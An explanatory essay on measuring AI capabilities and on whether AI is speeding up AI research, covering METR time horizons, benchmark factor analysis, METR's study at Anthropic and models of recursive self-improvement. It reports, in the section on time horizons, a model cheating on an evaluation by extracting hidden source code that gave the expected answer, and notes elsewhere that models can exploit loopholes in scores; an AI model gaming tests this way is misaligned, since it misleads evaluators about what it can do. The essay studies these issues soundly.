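The most striking successes are in mathematics. When the research organisation Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. OpenAI published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers alongside the model. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), notes that several AI systems got perfect scores on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. By August, AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that passed computer proof checkers. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime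 numbers.

Percentages like these rank models but don't measure how much the models differ in ability. If all the problems in a benchmark are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, but the same rise in score takes a much larger gain when the difficulty varies widely. Once a model scores close to 100%, the test can't distinguish it from a better one.

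Results from games are more mixed. Games test whether an agent can try things out and improve over several hours. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in about 112,000 steps over several months. A month later the company's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra considers not far from a ten-year-old's time. But both games are decades old, and a model's training data can include a great deal about them.

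*Slay the Spire 2* is a newer card game with less to memorise. Agents with software tailored to the game succeeded in 6 of 10 runs at its basic difficulty and in none of 21 runs two levels higher. Cotra judges this to be well below how a top player would do with 50 hours of practice. The agents probably had less practice than that, but Cotra doubts that more practice would have closed the gap.

Everyday organising is another weak area. Cotra asked whether an agent could plan a child's birthday party for about twenty guests by finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies and ordering food within a budget. Every component seemed within reach, but as of August 2026 no one had documented an agent doing the whole job. A wedding for 100 guests was clearly too much, which Cotra attributes to poor reliability and judgement. AI had also not yet turned a one-paragraph request into a coherent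 four-minute film with two characters and a plot. The best examples found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis, but can't do a video editor's job. This is one employer's impression and not a test, though Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and has no obvious reason to understate the model's abilities.

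Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested models on office work more directly by giving six of them real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Epoch is a single research organisation judging its own kind of work, so the result may not hold for an insurance office. But it shows that a model can lead the standard benchmarks and still fall short of an ordinary employer's requirements.

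Most of these measures leave out physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to assess the mind rather than the machinery attached to it. A system could therefore score 100% on their AGI test without being able to control a robot well enough to tidy a kitchen. Burnell and colleagues do include motor movements among the outputs they would test.

### Averages and minimums

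Whether a system with uneven abilities counts as broad depends on how one combines its high and low scores. Suppose a system has five abilities, and its score for each is the percentage of people it outperforms.

| Ability | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 80 |
| Coding | 40 | 75 |
| Writing | 60 | 80 |
| Interpreting video | 30 | 55 |
| Learning on the job | 10 | 10 |
| **Average** | **36** | **60** |
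| **Minimum** | **10** | **10** |

If the bar is the median person, at 50, the system's average passes it during the year, but its minimum doesn't rise. If the system came to outperform everyone at the other four abilities, its average would be 82, but its minimum would still be 10.

The total AGI score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, but the lowest score on any one ability stayed at zero. A later model that scored zero on storing memories and full marks on everything else would have an AGI score of 90%.

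For many purposes, a system's average ability is the better guide, because people can give an AI the work it does well and keep the rest. A mathematician can use a system for proofs even if it is bad at planning events. But when one system has to do a whole job, its weakest relevant ability can limit the result. An assistant that forgets every correction overnight will repeat the same mistakes, however well it writes. Superintelligence means surpassing people at virtually all cognitive tasks, so whether it has arrived depends more on a system's weakest abilities than on its average.

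### Whether abilities rise together

The choice between an average and a minimum would matter less if all abilities rose together. Psychologists have a method for checking whether they do. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, applies the same analysis to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. The calculation has five steps.

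1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that each benchmark counts equally.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. It is 1 if two benchmarks rank and space the models identically, and 0 if their scores are unrelated.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component, or general factor, and each model's value on it is its G-score.
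5. Work out what share of all the variation in the table this one number accounts for.

The last step has a simple answer if there are $K$ benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation $r$, which is zero or positive:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With four unrelated benchmarks, the share is 25%, no more than any single benchmark would account for. If each pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.9, the share rises to 92.5%, so one number can describe almost all of the differences between the models.

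Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, the general factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, whereas in people it usually accounts for 40–60%.

Krakauer then used four benchmarks to compare periods. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and the general factor's share was 92%. The share fell to 80% among seven models from the following six months. Among four models from late 2024 and 2025, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering, the average correlation was 0.43 and the share was 64%. A second factor seemed to separate mathematics and hard science questions, at which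 the reasoning models excelled, from broad recall of knowledge.

Reasoning training may have raised some abilities more than others, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so the general factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. The early figures are probably too high as well. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, so mixing generations makes any two benchmarks look related. Companies also train on overlapping text and aim for good scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, in which the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation.

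The method has a more serious limitation for measuring breadth. It analyses differences between models, so it cannot use a benchmark on which every model scores zero. Storing memories, which has two scores of zero, would drop out of the table. All five of Krakauer's main benchmarks also consist of written problems, so the models' scores could rise in perfect step while some ability outside the table did not improve.

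### Difficulty measured in human hours

Percentages from different benchmarks have no common unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time $t$:

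$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

A technical note by METR (2026) gives an AI's time horizon for any success rate $p$ as $h\,(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 10 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of $h$, or 2.5 hours. If $\beta$ is 0.5 instead, the 80% horizon is less than 40 minutes. An AI with a long 50% horizon can therefore still be unreliable on tasks of an hour or two.

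The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex program where each fix reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a manager could hand them to a thousand people at once.

The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last is METR's estimate as reported in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

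| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| OpenAI o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

By this measure, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every three months counting only models since 2024. It soon became too long for the tasks to measure well, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set used for the table. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks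 that take a human about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

### How exact the hours are

The growth of the time horizon is better established than its value for any one model. Before the November update, METR's set of 228 tasks included only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of these and estimated the times for the other 26. When it switched to this set from an earlier one of 170 tasks, its figure for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its figure for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

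*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would affect the trend by making the long tasks look shorter than they should.

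Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth while horizons were passing through that range may thus be an effect of the scale. Beyond 30 minutes, the relation between human time and difficulty for AI is close to the one METR assumes, so the scale can't explain the growth since horizons passed that point.

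Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating. Finding such loopholes takes some capability, but the result doesn't show that the model can do the task.

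METR's main task set also covers a narrow range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and results vary a lot even there. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in those fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

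### Work that no program can mark

METR's main tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Most jobs, by contrast, depend on earlier conversations and on knowing the people involved, and the boss may not know what a good result looks like until it arrives.

There are two reasons to expect AI to do worse on such work than on the benchmarks. First, in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success, so each attempt has to be judged. Developers can quickly test code by running it and can check many mathematical answers, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction is a good one. Second, researchers also prefer tasks with clear answers when they choose tests, so benchmarks contain a lot of the kind of work that training improves most.

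METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when scoring was based on the whole result instead of a program's checks. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to its ability. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

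In more work of this sort for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and both are judged by human opinion. But the complete failure at designing evaluations is notable because that task is close to the work AI companies most want to automate.

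*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam had no METR measurements for these models and inferred them from Epoch's index of general capability. But the ratios would still be large even if those estimates were considerably off, and they are consistent with METR's finding about messy tasks.

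### The case that progress spreads

Patel replies that new learning methods have repeatedly spread beyond the field where they started. Researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. It turned out to be very good at predicting text of all kinds and at generating images. Developers worked out how to train reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the resulting models proved useful in many other areas. On this view, it matters little that AI improves first where results are easy to check, because the methods developed there will later improve everything else. Patel concedes that current systems are still worse than people at almost everything, but points out that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything.

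Cindy Wu, a critic, objects that most of the effort lies in turning vague goals into something a computer can score without the model gaming the score. Patel replies that some checkable measures already capture general ability, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. This is sensible, and the *Slay the Spire 2* results suggest that such a measure would still have plenty to detect. But it doesn't fully answer Wu's objection, because training a system on many unfamiliar games may make it good at unfamiliar games and little else.

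The transformer and reasoning training show that a method developed for one kind of task can work for others, but not that skill at one task carries over to another. A network design that works for translation can also work for images, but only after someone has trained it on images. A model's skill at proofs doesn't necessarily make it better at organising a wedding, even if the same training method could, given suitable data and a way to judge the results. Past transfers are therefore good evidence that developers will be able to improve many of the weak areas, but much weaker evidence that those areas will improve by themselves as models get better at mathematics and coding.

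METR's finding of similar trends in several fields supports Patel's argument, since it suggests that many weak abilities are behind rather than stuck. If a field's horizon is a sixteenth as long as software's and both double every four months, the field is sixteen months behind. The AGI scores also support this, since seven of the ten abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including vision and hearing, which have little to do with proofs or code. Storing new memories is the hardest case for the argument, because both models scored zero and there is no trend to extend.

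## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If current training methods don't improve an ability, improving it may require a new method. People invented nearly all the methods now in use, but AI companies are handing a growing share of that work to their own models. This could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting AI speeds it up further.

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held an expert workshop on AI speeding up AI research. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers think research is on its way to full automation, which could accelerate AI rapidly, while others see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Tests of finished models can't resolve this disagreement, because they don't show how much AI helped to build the models. AI companies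 hold most of the evidence and decide what outsiders may publish about it.

### The feedback loop

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. The better machine could then design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument leaves out how much work each improvement takes. If each one took ten times as much work as the last, the process would soon stall.

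Tom Davidson and colleagues built an economic model of the idea that includes this cost. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, uses such a model to study a "software intelligence explosion", in which better algorithms speed up progress without new hardware. Forethought argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then be much faster than today. Whether it would keep accelerating depends on whether the extra research done by better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

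A simple version of the model has two equations:

$$R = L^{b}K^{1-b} \qquad\qquad \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k\,\frac{R}{A^{c}}$$

- $A$ is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. $\dot{A}/A$ is its growth rate.
- $R$ is research effort, which combines labour $L$ with computing power for experiments $K$. The weight $b$ is between 0 and 1. If it is one half, doubling the labour alone raises research effort by a factor of only 1.4.
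- $c$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the same effort produces half as much growth once the software is twice as efficient.
- $k$ is a constant.

The returns parameter, $r = 1/c$, is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

Once AI does all the research, labour depends on the software. Suppose $L$ is proportional to $A^{a}$. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $a$ is about 1, or higher if each researcher also does better work. With $K$ fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to $A^{ab-c}$. Progress accelerates if $a \times b \times r$ is greater than 1 and slows if it is less.

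Small differences in these numbers matter a lot. If $b$ is 0.5, $r$ is 1.5 and $a$ is 1, the product is 0.75 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 12% longer than the last. If $a$ is 2 instead, the product is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 21% less time. If the first doubling took six months, the equations would then produce infinitely many doublings within 29 months, so some limit that they leave out would have to prevent this. These values are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the three parameters well.

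The condition applies to research that AI does by itself. While people still do part of the work, AI can speed up research whether or not the loop would later sustain itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has published the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

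The team received benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try out the models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the team also received the dates on which most employees got access to them. The team could therefore place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

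| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making about two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year. The confidence interval makes this figure look more exact than it is because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which METR found fit the data about equally well. The figure is lower when all developers are included, which METR said may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or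 because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks and draws partly on evidence that METR couldn't publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it is less sure what did. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help,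 although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

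The benchmark trend is public evidence that outsiders can dispute, while the 80% figure is the opinion of well-placed observers. Anthropic had reached a similar figure for the speed-up. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up that was still less than twofold. The unpublished version gave a central estimate just below twofold, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

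Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of 2 as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Other explanations for the faster progress

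In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also had a break in their trend. Their rate of improvement on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the pace of the whole industry did not double twice. On this account, Anthropic may simply have got the gains from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

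The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fit a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting change in pace, but thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule that out. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

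The late arrival of reasoning training is a serious alternative explanation for the pace of progress in late 2025, and METR believes that causes other than AI mattered then. It is less clear whether reasoning training also explains the pace a year later. A single new method should make the trend steeper once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research by a growing amount should keep making it steeper. A year of scores from a few models is too little data to tell a steeper straight line from an upward curve. If the pace rises again without another new training method or faster growth in computing power, the case for AI's role will be much stronger.

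Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the feedback loop is no less likely to sustain itself if AI added little research labour. In that case, the same research effort must have produced more progress than before, which suggests a higher returns parameter. This is right if the research itself became more productive, but a one-time gain from reasoning training would be weak evidence of how hard the next improvements will be to find.

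### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more with a three-step calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates software from hardware. Capabilities depend on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two parts add up. Let the old overall growth rate be 1, and let computing power have supplied a share $s$ of it. Software supplied the remaining $1-s$. If the overall rate rises to 2 while computing power grows as before, software must now supply $2-s$. Its growth rate has therefore risen by a factor of

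$$\frac{2-s}{1-s}$$

This is 2.5 if $s$ is one third and 3 if $s$ is one half. Cotra uses a rounded range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

The second step separates labour from experiments, since better algorithms come from researchers who test their ideas on computers. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, $b$ is one half in the formula for research effort, and doubling the effort by labour alone takes four times the labour. The required increase in labour is the square of the increase in software progress, so a 2 to 3 times increase in software progress requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

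In the third step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Before AI helped much, companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI must supply ever more labour to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

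An uplift of 10 means that everyone works as if they had ten days for each calendar day. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration, which covers meetings and thinking as well as coding. Having ten times as many staff would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table shows the first two steps applied to other values in METR's range, assuming that AI caused the whole speed-up.

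| Overall pace | Labour uplift if $s$ = 1/3 | Labour uplift if $s$ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3 times | 16 | 25 |

METR would not be surprised if software progress were 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, and the implied labour uplift differs about tenfold between those two values. The calculation also assumes that labour and compute have equal weight. Under that assumption, tripling the pace of software progress requires a labour uplift of 9. The required uplift is about 5 if labour has a weight of two thirds, and 27 if it has a weight of one third.

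Cotra notes that an uplift of about 10 is surprisingly close to Anthropic staff's informal estimate of 12. The agreement adds little support for either figure, since the calculated one could easily be 3 or 20 and the staff estimate is also weak evidence. Cotra also argues that the speed-up could compound very quickly, which would bring superintelligence much sooner than most outside researchers have projected.

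### What staff say and what they produce

The estimate of 12 comes from polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, in which employees voted with emoji reactions. METR gave these polls little weight. In the spring it had criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

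People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, but the developers believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the experiment has become difficult to repeat. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI therefore drop out, so the measured benefit is probably too low. Some developers also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to record how long they spend on each task.

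The wording of the question also affects the answers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants said that AI made their work 3 times as fast at the median, but raised its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. AI can make a task much faster without adding much value if the task was barely worth doing.

Counting output avoids relying on opinion but can still mislead. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

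Coding is also only part of research. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and code and everything else have equal weight in the result. Eight times as much code then gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as much research. If half of the new lines contribute nothing, the multiple falls to 2. Applying Cotra's first two steps to an uplift of 2.8 gives an overall pace of about 1.3 to 1.5 times the old one, close to METR's estimate with all developers included. This may be too low for October, since the code figure is several months older and the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code.

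A stricter view is that every result needs code and thought in fixed proportions. In that case, even if code took no time to write, researchers who had spent half their day coding could only double their time for thinking, so both research and code would double at most. The amount of code rose by much more than that, so either thought is not such a strict limit, or the company is producing a lot of code that its research doesn't need.

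### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

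These figures are much lower than the benchmark results suggest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish about half of METR's tasks that take a person a working week, yet in the company's own work its agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon. Researchers presumably don't hand over tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the success rate on all research tasks of this length could be even lower.

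Agents can be useful even if they often fail. A 46% success rate saves a lot of work if a researcher can start ten tasks in a few minutes and quickly recognise the failures, but even 79% may save little if checking a result takes as long as producing it. Researchers seem to find the agents worthwhile, since the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices and some used as much as $23,000.

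*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI found that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to rise by less than those measures. People still choose the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

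### Experiments, attention and other limits

Computing power for experiments is the most commonly cited obstacle to a self-sustaining loop. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a team that codes its tests in hours instead of days must still wait for chips, power and clean data. Suppose a project requires four days of human work and six days of running experiments. If AI reduced the human work to nothing, the project would take six days instead of ten, making it only about 1.7 times as fast.

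Researchers can respond by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models or working on other projects while they wait. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more. But trying more ideas requires more chips, so researchers who use AI this way reach the limit on chips sooner, whereas better judgement about which ideas to test would ease it.

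Davidson considers the strictest versions of the compute objection refuted, since extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without hitting a compute limit. This inference depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the speed-up. Davidson still finds it plausible that computing power will become the main constraint later. Some algorithms may work, or be discoverable, only in larger training runs, in which case software progress would slow if companies couldn't keep enlarging their runs.

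*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for a limit and had good evidence against it, or merely saw no sign of one in the material it received.

Human attention is also scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as its employees. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half their working week. In response, employees build tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and less on technical expertise. Attention would be less of a limit if AI could reliably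 check AI's work, but a company that stopped reading the output would have less control over what its agents were doing.

### From narrow skill to broad ability

An AI that surpassed everyone at AI research alone would still be narrow, but Patel argues that it would lead to broad ability. Present systems improve fastest where a computer can check the results, as it can in much of AI research. For example, a researcher can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. An AI trained on such measures could therefore become very good at finding better ways to train models, and those methods would improve the next model at many other things. Patel imagines that AI researchers could make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

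The argument depends on AI systems finding general learning methods, as human researchers did with the transformer. Skill at AI research doesn't have to turn directly into skill at law or event planning. Human researchers didn't have to be experts in law to build models that can draft contracts.

Data may limit how much AI can speed up AI research, because even a good learning method needs something to learn from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Patel concludes that machine learning researchers can make such improvements without expertise in any other field,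 so AI systems doing research could too.

The finding is encouraging for pre-training, where ordinary text supplies both the examples and the answers. It is less informative about reinforcement learning, a later stage in which someone must judge each attempt. Better text filtering doesn't reveal whether a negotiation went well or whether a manager hired the right person. An AI researcher might find a way to solve this problem, but the study doesn't show that it would.

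Cindy Wu's objection that defining a good measure is most of the work applies here too. An AI that does research by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a score will get better at whatever the score rewards, including exploiting any loopholes in it. In reply, Patel adds two general measures to the test of playing an unfamiliar video game: how many open mathematical problems a system can solve, and whether a system trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. A system that passed all three tests would be hard to dismiss as narrow, but they all have clear right answers or scores, and none measures whether the system remembers a colleague's correction a month later.

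AI systems would also have to help design the measures, and they did this badly in METR's November tests. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. People can design the measures for now, as they do when training today's models, but progress on the weak abilities would then depend on how fast people can work out what to test.

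## Forecasts from trends and quantitative models

Faster research brings superintelligence closer, but we can't estimate a date without also knowing how much progress is still needed. Forecasters choose a quantity that has grown steadily, decide what level corresponds to a milestone, and work out when the trend will reach that level. They usually have better evidence for the trend than for their choice of level.

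### Effective compute

The usual quantity is effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade. Better hardware has given buyers about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, and companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on it each year. Algorithms have also become about 3 times as efficient each year, so developers need a third of the computing power to reach the same performance. The three effects multiply:

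$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10. Growth in spending is the most likely to stop, since at 2.5 times a year, spending would be about a hundred times as high after five years. If it stopped, hardware and algorithms would still provide at least fourfold growth a year.

| Case | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 10 times | 100,000 times |
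| Spending stops growing | 4 times | about 1,000 times |
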